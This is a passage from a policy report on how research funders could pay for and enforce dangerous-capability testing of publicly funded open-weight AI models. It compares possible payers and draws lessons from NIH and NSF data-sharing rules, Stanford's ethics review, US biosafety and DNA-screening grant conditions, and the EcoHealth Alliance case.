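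A developer's size should matter more for who pays for testing than for how much testing its model gets. A three-person laboratory could build a virus-design model as hazardous as one from a large institute. If the laboratory can't afford the test, the funder should pay for it or refuse to fund the model's release.

### Comparing the payers

Each of the four possible payers has a serious weakness:

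| Payer | Independence | Capacity | Delay | Burden on small teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, from its award | Weak | Depends on the team | Short | Heavy |
| Funder, from a separate budget line | Good if the evaluator reports to the funder | Has to hire experts | Six to nine months for a new tender | Light |
| Public testing body | Good | Expert but stretched | Weeks if it has room, otherwise unknown | Light |
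| Philanthropic pool | Depends on the donors | Small | Months | Light, apart from applications |

#### The recipient, from its award

Some recipients, such as OpenEuroLLM, pay for evaluation out of their projects. OpenEuroLLM's team tests its models on the same publicly funded supercomputers it uses to train them. This is the quickest arrangement because the team already knows the model and can test it during training, but it is also the one in which testing competes most directly with research for computing power.

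A developer that tests its own model also wants to publish it. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, warns that developers have incentives to downplay risks when others rely solely on their internal tests. Hiring an outside firm doesn't entirely solve this, because the firm would depend on the developer for its fee. Openness helps a little, since anyone can rerun a public benchmark and expose a false score, but only once the weights are out and it is too late to stop the release.

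The grant recipient should pay for the screen and the worst-case fine-tuning, where its knowledge of the model is most useful. It should not choose or pay the outside reviewer.

#### The funder, from a separate budget line

The Digital Europe Programme, which pays for OpenEuroLLM, also funds a separate €9 million tender for testing, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes six lots, including one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and one on cybersecurity. The tender is meant to help the AI Office enforce the AI Act, so it does not guarantee a test for a model below the systemic-risk threshold. Still, it is a precedent for one programme paying separately for building models and for testing them.

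If the funder pays the evaluator directly from a separate budget line, the developer can't save money by hiring a lenient one. The funder has its own conflict of interest, because it wants its flagship project to succeed. It can reduce this conflict by letting the evaluator publish its conclusions, except for hazardous details, without the funder's approval.

Contracting out safety testing takes months. DSIT published its tender, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024), on 13 August 2024 and signed the contract with Deloitte on 10 February 2025. The EU tender opened in May 2025, and in February 2026 SecureBio (2026) announced that it was in the consortium that won the weapons lot. If NSF had opened a tender in November 2026 and taken six months to sign a contract, it would have done so about three months after the date Ai2 gave for OMAI's first major model.

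A funder can avoid most of this delay by signing a standing agreement with one or two evaluators before any model is ready. DSIT bought its Prolific studies through an existing purchasing framework for AI services, without publishing a new call for competition. Several research funders could share an agreement, since few will fund more than one or two risky models a year.

#### A public testing body

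AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the EU AI Office have expertise that a research council would struggle to build, and they could test a public model at no charge to its developers. They also buy much of their capacity from outside contractors. In 2025, DSIT signed four contracts for AISI, with Deloitte, Prolific, Rethink Priorities and SaferAI, worth about £11 million in total. AISI (2025) also lists a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund that buys outside evaluations. The EU AI Office has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI to provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models on weapons risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

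These bodies are busy with the most capable models, and a mid-sized academic model would rightly be a low priority. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes all three as small teams that need to subcontract or rely on outside expertise to carry out their basic mandates. It also warns that political support for AISI has weakened. CAISI took about three weeks after the release of GLM-5.2 to publish its assessment. A delay of that length before a release would be acceptable, but nothing guarantees a grantee that speed.

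Axios reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model, often through a shared connection with usage limits. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan attributes such problems to the arrangement being voluntary, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. A funder could remove that problem by requiring the developer, as a condition of the grant, to hand over the weights a month before release. The testing body could then run the model on its own machines without relying on the developer's goodwill.

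A public testing body is best used for the few models that reach the last stage of testing. Funders should agree on this with the body in advance and pay for the extra work, because it may not have spare time for the tests a grant requires.

#### A philanthropic pool

Coefficient Giving ran a call for work on capability evaluations. In the version published under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. The call, now closed, covered harder benchmarks, better evaluation methods and better access for outside testers. It was designed to improve testing in general rather than to check a particular model before release. A team with a finished model would struggle to wait for the application process, which could take up to three weeks for a reply to a short first form and three more after a full proposal, before the detailed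 investigation began.

The money has had lasting value, though. An earlier call from the same funder supported Cybench, which the UK and US institutes used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Once a philanthropy has paid to develop such a test, a university can run it on an open-weight model for a few dollars.

The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, has paid for SecureBio's virology test and a test of about 1,000 prompts on bacteria. The forum's members have a commercial interest in how people measure AI risk, which is a reason for outside experts to check the tests but doesn't mean the questions are wrong. SecureBio has also worked for OpenAI, CAISI and the EU AI Office. None of those clients built OLMo or Apertus, so SecureBio could still evaluate either model independently.

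Founders Pledge made five grants totaling over $1 million in the first half of 2026. Three of them, worth $763,000, were for evaluation. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to test whether models manipulate people, and the EvalEval Coalition received $63,000. The $763,000 is about 0.5% of OMAI's budget. Philanthropy on this scale can't regularly pay for testing publicly funded models.

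Companies offer smaller sums. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service and lists worst-case and marginal risk among its suggested topics. A university team could use the credits to learn how to do worst-case fine-tuning. But a company that publishes open-weight models shouldn't pay for the decisive test of a competing model.

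### Does the requirement take money from research?

Critics can reasonably object that an unfunded testing requirement takes money from research. If NSF told Ai2 to test OMAI's models without increasing the award, the $750,000 for staff in the budget above would come out of researchers' salaries.

The requirement would also favour large institutions, because much of the cost doesn't depend on the size of the grant. Suppose a university receives $300,000 to build a small language model, and the screen takes three weeks of an engineer's time. If the engineer costs $250,000 a year, that is about $14,400, or almost 5 percent of the grant, compared with about 0.01 percent of OMAI's budget. A large institute may also already have a security team and biosafety staff, while a small group would have to find them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary benchmarks, whose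 rising cost burdens small academic groups and has left much of the work to private firms with more capital.

The usual reply is that the funder can make testing an allowable cost. US federal rules generally let recipients charge necessary and reasonable project expenses to the grant, and funders already treat some data-management costs this way. The funder could remove any doubt by stating in the call for proposals that testing is allowable.

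Permission to charge testing to the grant answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't increase the award. Unless the funder adds money, the recipient has to cut something else. In the EU, the grant may not even cover the full cost. If the Digital Europe Programme pays half of a university's expenses, the university has to find the other half of the testing bill. Recipients may also run out of time, because they can generally charge only costs from the award's budget period, and developers often finish models near its end. A funder could solve these problems by adding a supplement that pays 100 percent of testing costs and stays available for a few months after the research money ends.

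Small grants need a different solution, because a project that fine-tunes an existing chatbot to summarise court records shouldn't have to hire a biosecurity consultant. The funder could run the screen centrally for these projects, or exempt general-purpose models that are clearly weaker than those already available.

Funders can also save money by having grantees share test results, so that each project doesn't rerun the same tests on the same comparison models. According to Founders Pledge, CAISI has adopted a common format for evaluation results built by the EvalEval Coalition. If funders required grantees to deposit non-hazardous results in that format, later projects could reuse the comparison scores, provided the test settings matched. This would cost each team little and save the most for teams with the smallest budgets.

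## How well have data-sharing and ethics conditions worked?

Funders have found it easy to make researchers write a plan and much harder to make them carry it out. One US funder tried to collect data that its grantees were supposed to have made public, and recovered data from only about a quarter of the projects. Stanford University has had better results from an ethics review that researchers must complete before they receive funding, but the evidence that the review changes their research comes from one small survey. None of these conditions involved testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, so any lessons for testing are inferences.

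### The NIH data policy, step by step

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the government's main funder of medical research. Its Data Management and Sharing Policy took effect on 25 January 2023 and applies to research of any size that generates scientific data. The NIH's earlier requirement applied only to projects receiving at least $500,000 a year in direct costs, according to *How open science helps researchers succeed*.

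NIH requires grant applications to include a plan for managing and sharing data. In a 2019 draft of the policy, NIH proposed requiring plans only from applicants it was likely to fund, which would have spared the others the work. In its notice of the final policy, NIH (2020) reported that most commenters on this point opposed the idea or wanted it clarified. Applicants could not budget for data sharing before writing the plan, and universities wanted time to check promises they would have to keep. NIH also deleted a draft provision that would have let applicants answer some questions with "to be determined".

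Staff at the NIH institute that would fund the project then assess the plan. Peer reviewers may comment on the data-sharing budget, but their comments don't affect the proposal's score. This arrangement makes the assessments more consistent, but an excellent plan can't help a proposal win. A funder that wanted testing plans to influence its choice of projects would have to let reviewers score them.

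When NIH makes an award, the approved data-sharing plan becomes a term of that award. The recipient has to share the data by the time it publishes the associated paper or by the end of the award, whichever comes first. NIH expects researchers to share as much data as is appropriate and lets them set ethical, legal or technical limits in the plan, though many commenters had asked for a stronger commitment. Researchers therefore write their own binding commitments, which NIH staff approve. If a funder handled safety testing this way, developers would have a reason to propose easy tests.

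Recipients can charge staff time and repository fees to the grant. They can also pay in advance for a repository to keep the data after the project ends, but they have to do so during the award, because they can't legally spend NIH funds afterwards. That restriction would be more awkward for testing, because a recipient can't easily prepay for tests on a model that is still in training.

COGR, an association of US research universities, warned its members that they would need to cover new data-sharing costs that NIH or other sponsors might not pay.

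NIH can check compliance through recipients' regular progress reports. If a recipient breaks the terms, NIH may add special conditions or terminate the award, and it may consider the breach in later funding decisions. After the award ends, the only remaining penalty is the possible loss of future funding, which applies to the whole institution. These penalties are serious, but the policy lets NIH decide whether to use them.

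#### Simpler forms and fewer approvals

NIH has since changed how it collects plans and checks on them. NIH's *Reporting Data Management and Sharing (DMS) Plan Activities* (2024) announced new questions about data sharing in the annual progress report, which recipients began answering in October 2024. In February 2026, NIH replaced the written plan, which it had recommended keeping to two pages or fewer, with a form of mostly yes/no questions (NIH, 2026). Applicants state whether they will share the data as fully as is appropriate, whether they will do so on time, and whether the data will stay available for as long as the repository or journal requires. They can explain any limits in up to 300 words, and they list the types of data and the repositories in a short table. The form became compulsory for applications due on or after 25 May 2026.

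NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) followed in July. Recipients no longer need approval before changing an approved plan. Since 1 October 2026, they have reported changes and their progress on sharing in the annual report. During the 2027 fiscal year, NIH is also moving active awards to the new form, including those it made under the old 2003 policy. According to NIH's *2026 Pilot Data Management and Sharing Plan Format Available* (2026), the policy itself has not changed, only how the agency implements the plans and approaches compliance.

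The shorter form is easier to fill in and check, but NIH learns very little from a "yes" about what a researcher will do. Letting a laboratory switch repositories without prior approval is reasonable, but if a testing condition also dropped prior approval, a developer could drop a cyber test, publish the weights and tell the funder months later.

### NSF and Horizon Europe

NSF, which pays for much of OMAI, has required a data management plan from all its investigators since 2011. It tightened the rules in December 2025. Researchers must now make publications and their supporting data freely available at the time of publication, and must justify any exception in the plan, according to UC Irvine's *National Science Foundation Policy Supplements*. NSF previously let them wait up to 12 months to release a publication, but it has ended that delay, according to the University of Maine's *National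 Science Foundation Policy Update*.

NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2026) applies the latest revisions to grants and cooperative agreements awarded on or after 22 January 2026, so OMAI's August 2025 award predates them. In April 2026, NSF also replaced the PDF data-sharing plan with a web form that varies by research directorate, according to Duke Medical Center Library's *2026 Data Sharing Changes* (2026). A funder could use such a form to ask only AI projects about safety testing.

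Funders need to check the scope of any rule they copy. NIH's policy does not apply to infrastructure development. A testing condition with the same exemption might not cover OMAI at all, because NSF's share of the money comes from a research infrastructure programme.

NSF's older data-sharing rule also shows that a requirement can have little effect without enforcement. According to *What Drives Academic Data Sharing?*, a literature review, NSF has long required data sharing in its grant contracts but has enforced this inconsistently.

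Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, puts its data rules in the standard grant agreement. Recipients must write a data management plan, usually within the first six months, and keep it up to date. They must also deposit their data in a trusted repository and make it "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", which allows exceptions for reasons such as security. The Commission can reduce the grant if recipients don't comply. OpenEuroLLM is funded by a different programme, Digital Europe, so these terms do not automatically apply to it.

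### How much of the promised data can anyone get?

The most detailed evidence on a funder's data rule comes from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska. A trustee council managed the public damages Exxon paid and used some of the money for research. It required grantees to make their data public within a year of collecting it, but it didn't tell them how to archive the data or give them a place to put it. From 2012 to 2014 the council paid one full-time and three part-time staff to track down data from projects funded between 1989 and 2010.

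Couture, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing*, analysed the results. The team obtained data from 81 of the 315 projects, or 26 percent. Only 60 of those datasets, or 19 percent of the total, came with enough documentation to publish. The team recorded what had gone wrong in the other projects:

| Reason for failure | Projects | Share of failures |
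|---|---|---|
| Researcher replied, then contact was lost | 116 | 50% |
| No contact details, or no reply | 82 | 35% |
| Data no longer existed | 17 | 7% |
| Data not in digital form | 10 | 4% |
| Researcher refused | 4 | 2% |
| Researcher asked for more money | 3 | 1% |

Very few researchers refused outright, although some who stopped replying may have been refusing politely. The age of the data did not significantly affect whether the team recovered it, but it did affect whether the team could find the researcher's contact details.

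The 26 percent figure measures how much data the funder could still obtain, which is a harsher test than whether researchers met the deadline. Some grantees may have shared their data on time, but the team didn't begin its search until 2012, when the oldest projects were more than 20 years old. The council had collected data in the mid-1990s, but that collection has since disappeared.

The council wrote its data rule into formal policy only in 1994. Projects completed under the written rule had a slightly lower recovery rate, 24 percent, and the statistical analysis also linked the rule to less sharing. Couture and colleagues think other factors probably explain this. The policy's wording changed over the years, and they could record only whether a project had a formal rule. The data that researchers did send under the written rule was more likely to be good enough to publish. These results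 don't show that written rules discourage sharing, but this one clearly didn't achieve much by itself.

Journals that require authors to share data have done no better. Couture and colleagues compared their result with five earlier studies, in which researchers who asked for data obtained between 10 and 44 percent of it. *Promoting Data Sharing* argues that sharing is still uncommon in most fields, apart from some with a long history of it, such as astrophysics, climate research and genomics.

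Newer evidence mostly concerns data-sharing plans. NIH reported in February 2026 that it had evaluated more than 1,100 plans since the policy took effect. It found most of them acceptable, either immediately or after minor revisions, and complained mainly that many were too long and contained unnecessary detail. It gave no figure for how many researchers had shared the data they promised, and an acceptable plan is not evidence that they did. Many of the first awards under the policy are probably still running, so a full count would be premature.

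*Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals*, a study of dental research, found that papers with declared funding were more likely to include a statement on whether readers can get the data. Funders' rules may be one reason, but better-funded teams may also be more careful about including one. The study also counted statements that the data was unavailable.

*German funders' data sharing policies* reports on interviews with staff at German funding agencies, who broadly agreed that they could use grant money to influence how researchers handle data. Most also agreed that researchers had too few incentives to share their data, and several agencies were considering giving credit for sharing when they assess researchers.

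### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's scheme differs from the data policies because researchers don't get the money until they finish the process. The university set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives out AI research grants. Ordinary research ethics boards in the United States protect the people who take part in studies. Under the federal rule that governs them, they should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so they would normally not review how strangers might misuse a published model.

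*Ethics & Society Review* describes how Stanford University reviews grant proposals for risks to society. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal that identifies the main risks and what they will do about them. The funder, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), first judges the proposals on merit and sends only those it wants to fund to an ethics panel, whose members come from fields such as computer science, philosophy and medicine. Over one or two weeks, the panel raises further risks and suggests ways to reduce them, and the researchers reply in writing, often with new commitments. The panel then makes a recommendation to HAI, which releases the money. If the researchers can't reduce a serious risk enough, the panel tells HAI that it doesn't think the benefits outweigh the risks.

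The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All the researchers who answered a survey were willing to submit future projects to the review (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 100 percent), and 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project (37 to 77 percent).

These intervals show how small the survey was. If all *n* people in a survey say yes, the lower end of the standard exact interval is 0.025^(1/*n*). For 26 people this is 0.868, which rounds to 87 percent, and 15 out of 26 is 58 percent, so about 15 people said that the review had affected their design. They were describing their own behaviour to a university that would decide on their future grants, and there was no comparison group. The survey is good evidence that researchers tolerated the condition, but weak evidence that it made their research safer.

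The scheme has lasted and grown. In a letter to NSF, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in research funding. Reviewers identified a risk of bias in 80 percent of HAI projects and of deliberate misuse in 61 percent. Stanford HAI also warned that misuse is often difficult to prevent once a technology has left the laboratory.

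One of its examples involves a tool similar to the models discussed earlier. Researchers proposed an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be, and while filling in the statement they realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the panel for help. This led the panel to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

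The review clearly changed how this team thought about the risk. But the developer of an open-weight model couldn't monitor the model's use in this way. The process also didn't require anyone to measure how useful the tool would be to a poisoner.

Stanford HAI still uses the ethics review. Its *2026 Seed Grants* call for proposals, due in August 2026, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and asks for a one-page ethics statement. It now also lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. In the previous round, HAI funded 29 of the 272 teams that applied, according to its *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026). The panel reviews only the likely winners, which saves it most of the work, but every applicant still has to write a statement.

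The 2026 call, as written, would be poorly suited to safety testing. Winners need special permission to spend the money on outside consultants or contractors, which would make it hard to hire an independent evaluator. The final report covers findings, impact, future plans and publications, but winners don't have to say whether they kept their ethics commitments.

#### Ethics conditions at larger funders

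Stanford's panel benefits from being small and local, but larger funders also review ethics before paying out. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers ethics reviews of 4,936 proposals selected for funding over four years of the EU's previous research programme. Some of the proposals received only conditional clearance. A big funder can evidently review ethics on this scale, though these reviews dealt with research ethics in general rather than AI.

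In the United States, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 similarly gave NSF 24 months to start asking applicants about ethical, social, safety and security issues, according to PolicyRisk's *Research ethics*. Reviewers can take the answers into account. The deadline passed on 9 August 2024, and NSF requested comments on the subject later that month. The American Educational Research Association was still responding in December (AERA, 2024).

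If NSF carries out this provision fully, it could ask a project like OMAI about dangerous capabilities without a new law. The duty is weak, however, because applicants may answer that no risks are apparent. The provision would still improve on the "broader impacts" criterion. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders tend to word such criteria around public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harms.

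AI conferences have tried reviewing ethics after the research is done, when papers are submitted. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers on condition that the authors dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of these reviews looked at single years or at ethical practice in general, and did not measure whether the reviews changed the research. Conferences also cannot control the release of model weights, which developers often publish before they submit a paper.

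### What carries over to model testing

A funder that approves a testing plan still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. NIH found most of its 1,100 plans acceptable but didn't learn from them how much data researchers had shared, and a funder of open models could make the same mistake. The funder should still ask for a plan at the start, because the developer needs to budget for testing. But it should treat the condition as met only when the developer delivers results, including the scores and the version of the model tested.

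Someone also has to check those results, preferably while the project is running. In the Alaskan case, 85 percent of the failures came from problems contacting the researchers. If the council's three part-time staff each worked half the week for two years, the recovery took about five person-years, or more than three weeks for each project that produced any data. Checking a test report before release would take much less time, since the team that trained the model would still be at work. Research councils also fund far fewer large models than datasets, so they could read every report.

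Shared tools can make compliance easier. The Alaskan council gave its grantees no archive, whereas genomics, where sharing is normal, has open databases. Couture and colleagues recommend that funders provide data-sharing tools and technical support as well as enforcing their rules more strictly. For model testing, the equivalent tools would be a common set of tests, a database of comparison scores and a reporting template such as the one by McCaslin and colleagues.

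A template has to ask for the right things, though. If a form asked only "Have you tested the model for dangerous capabilities?", a developer could honestly answer yes after running a refusal benchmark. NIH's new form does better by asking researchers to name a repository, where someone can look for the data. A testing form could likewise ask which test was run, what the model scored and what the best comparable open-weight model scored.

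### Why late testing is worse than late data

A researcher who misses a data-sharing deadline can still share the data later. The Alaskan team published datasets long after the original projects had ended, and they were still useful to other scientists. A developer that tests a model six months after release may learn that it is dangerous, but by then other people have copies. NIH's penalties come after the breach, so they suit late data-sharing much better than late safety testing. Annual progress reports are also too slow for a model that anyone can copy as soon as it is released.

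In other ways a testing condition should be easier to enforce. A funder may not notice for years that a dataset is missing, but it can see a model on a download site on the day of release and ask for the test report. Scientists also often hold on to data to publish more papers from it before their competitors can, whereas the developers of an open model want to release it. If they can't release it until they finish testing, they have a strong reason to finish.

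Stanford's review also withholds money, but it does so before the research begins, when there is no model to test. The panel can judge a proposal and require researchers to make commitments about it. A funder of open models would need to pause the project again between training and release. By then the developer would have spent most of the grant, so the funder would have to withhold permission to publish the weights instead of money.

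## What do biosafety conditions on grants show?

US funders have attached safety duties to biology grants for fifty years. These duties are the closest parallel to a testing condition on AI models because they also guard against severe harm that is hard to undo. They have let the government set rules for many laboratories without passing a law. But they depend heavily on researchers judging their own work. In the best-known case of a breach, the government took more than five years to impose its final penalty. The newest policy also does not cover most of the work of building AI models.

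### From the 1976 guidelines to the 2024 policy

In 1976 NIH issued guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have combined from different sources. The guidelines sort experiments by risk and state what containment each one needs. They bind institutions because NIH makes them a term of its awards, not because they are a regulation, as NIH (2026) notes in a table comparing its current and proposed rules.

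Institutions do much of the oversight themselves. Each must register an Institutional Biosafety Committee with NIH, and the committee reviews the riskier experiments before or as they begin. The institution must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some laboratory exposures immediately. A university that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines to all such research on its premises, including work that a company pays for.

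NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and cut paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions would give NIH a written assurance of compliance, and NIH would have to approve it every four years. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

A second line of policy deals with research that someone could misuse. It began after two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. In 2012 the government told its agencies to check their own projects for seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy extended the duty to universities and other institutions, which had to set up review committees. Guidance in 2017 called for a separate review before funding research expected to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens.

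The 2024 policy, which merged these rules and covered many more pathogens, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement came more than ten months after that deadline.

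### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July, though the White House released it eight days later. It sorts research into four groups:

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an independent body has reviewed it |
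| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after the agency has assessed the threat and the local oversight |

Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two tests. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's protection against it or recreating an extinct pathogen. Second, it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Research counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function only if experts would see a non-trivial likelihood of such an outcome, which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

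#### Who checks what

Before applying for money, the principal investigator must determine whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If it might meet one, the investigator and an institutional committee write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.

A designated official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate, and the institution attests that it has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher's answer is correct. The funding agency checks the attestations again and looks for risky projects that the applicants failed to identify.

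If the agency is considering a potential gain-of-function project, the researcher and the committee must write a full risk assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan must explain how the researchers will change the experiments to keep them from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. Everything then goes to a single government-wide review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 for emergencies and urgent national security work. The agency makes the final decision.

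The policy calls this body an independent third party, but federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It is independent of the applicant, which matters most here, but less clearly independent of an agency that wants to fund a favourite project. It must name its members and publish its recommendations each year, leaving out sensitive details.

After the award, the institutional committee reviews the mitigation plan at least once a year. If the work begins to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

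#### Audits and penalties

A researcher who answers "no" avoids the extra review, so the system needs some check on negative answers. The policy lets the review body randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. At the full rate, a researcher who submitted one false "no" a year for three years would have a 58 percent chance of facing at least one audit (1 − 0.75³). The auditor would then have to notice the problem from the documents.

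Stiff penalties partly make up for the modest odds of being caught. The agency can revoke funding immediately and bar the offender from federal life sciences money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to check their staff's answers carefully. Awards will also include a statement that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which opens the way to claims under the False Claims Act. This US law against defrauding the government lets whistleblowers sue and keep a share of what the government recovers.

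#### Which deadlines did agencies meet?

Counting from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The policy gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in its section on implementation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter one.

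It is unclear from public sources whether agencies met the October and November deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing updated on 16 November, describes implementation as ongoing and doesn't mention the review body. That is weak evidence that agencies missed a deadline, because a short briefing on AI has little reason to cover the matter.

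A review requirement works as a ban until there is a body to do the reviewing. NIH is keeping projects it has flagged as potential gain-of-function research on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. It began pausing them in the spring and summer of 2025, so some laboratories had already waited a year when the new policy appeared.

### How the policies treat computer models

The July policy covers a proposal to make or modify a dangerous organism, even if the design came from a computer. But it says that purely computational research, including the development of models and software, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Those entities are foreign countries, institutions and individuals that the government will list. The exemption includes using software to design new forms of biological agents.

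A federally funded team could train a model to design viruses and publish the weights without the policy stopping it, but the policy would apply in full if the team then asked for money to build one of those viruses. The team would probably still have to submit an attestation for the modelling project, since the policy's definition of life sciences research includes genomics and bioinformatics. It could truthfully answer "no", because gain-of-function research means research "with a biological agent", and a model trained on sequences does not involve one. Building a general text model such as OLMo falls outside the definition of life sciences research.

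The 2024 policy did not regulate computational work either, but it encouraged institutions to voluntarily oversee computational research that could produce models directly enabling someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. The 2026 policy does not. Instead, the White House's science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described the result as a clear line between high-risk research and purely technological studies.

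There is a reasonable argument for placing the condition on the laboratory work. As the Congressional Research Service points out, a design has no practical effect until someone makes it and shows that it works, and many AI designs may not work. A rule on laboratory work would catch a harmful design whichever model produced it. But a grant condition covers only people with federal grants, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may not have one. The next safeguard is then the company that sells the DNA.

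### The condition on buying synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence that a customer sends them. Screening means checking whether the sequence comes from something dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups began working on safeguards after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and that screening software for voluntary use followed in the mid-2000s.

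Voluntary screening of gene orders puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because a highly paid employee has to investigate each suspicious order. She proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, which would bring those companies customers.

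In 2024 the US government made buying synthetic nucleic acids from a compliant supplier a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office. OSTP, the White House science office, set out the requirement in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI, so it was partly a response to AI from the start. Buyers would probably have to start checking their suppliers on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

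Suppliers attested to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is typical. In a few sentences, the company states that it follows the framework and promises to update the statement if anything changes. The document doesn't describe the company's screening method or give any test results.

Nine days after the framework took effect for buyers, Executive Order 14292 told officials to revise or replace it too. They finished 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. In the meantime, nobody could be sure which rules would last. On 2 October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October companies would have to screen sequences by what they do, rather than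 by resemblance to a listed pathogen. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

The White House released the replacement on 5 November 2026. Suppliers must now send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. These must not run a job that no verified screener has approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. A grant recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

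The main improvement is that the government will check suppliers' screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the policy moves away from relying on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NIST will test the screeners, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. NTI adds that NIST will also try to defeat the screening. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, about three and a half years after the first framework.

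### EcoHealth Alliance

The best-documented breach of a biosafety term involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. In 2014 NIH began funding it to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided in 2016 that the planned experiments did not need the stricter federal review, but added a safety condition to the award. If a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop and tell NIH immediately.

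This condition was well written because it set a numerical threshold and specified what the researchers had to do when they reached it. But NIH depended on the researchers to report the result.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | EcoHealth's fifth-year progress report falls due |
| August 2021 | EcoHealth submits the report |
| October 2021 | NIH tells Congress that EcoHealth failed to report increased virus growth promptly |
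| January 2023 | The US health department's inspector general publishes an audit |
| May 2024 | The department suspends EcoHealth's funding |
| January 2025 | The department bars EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years |

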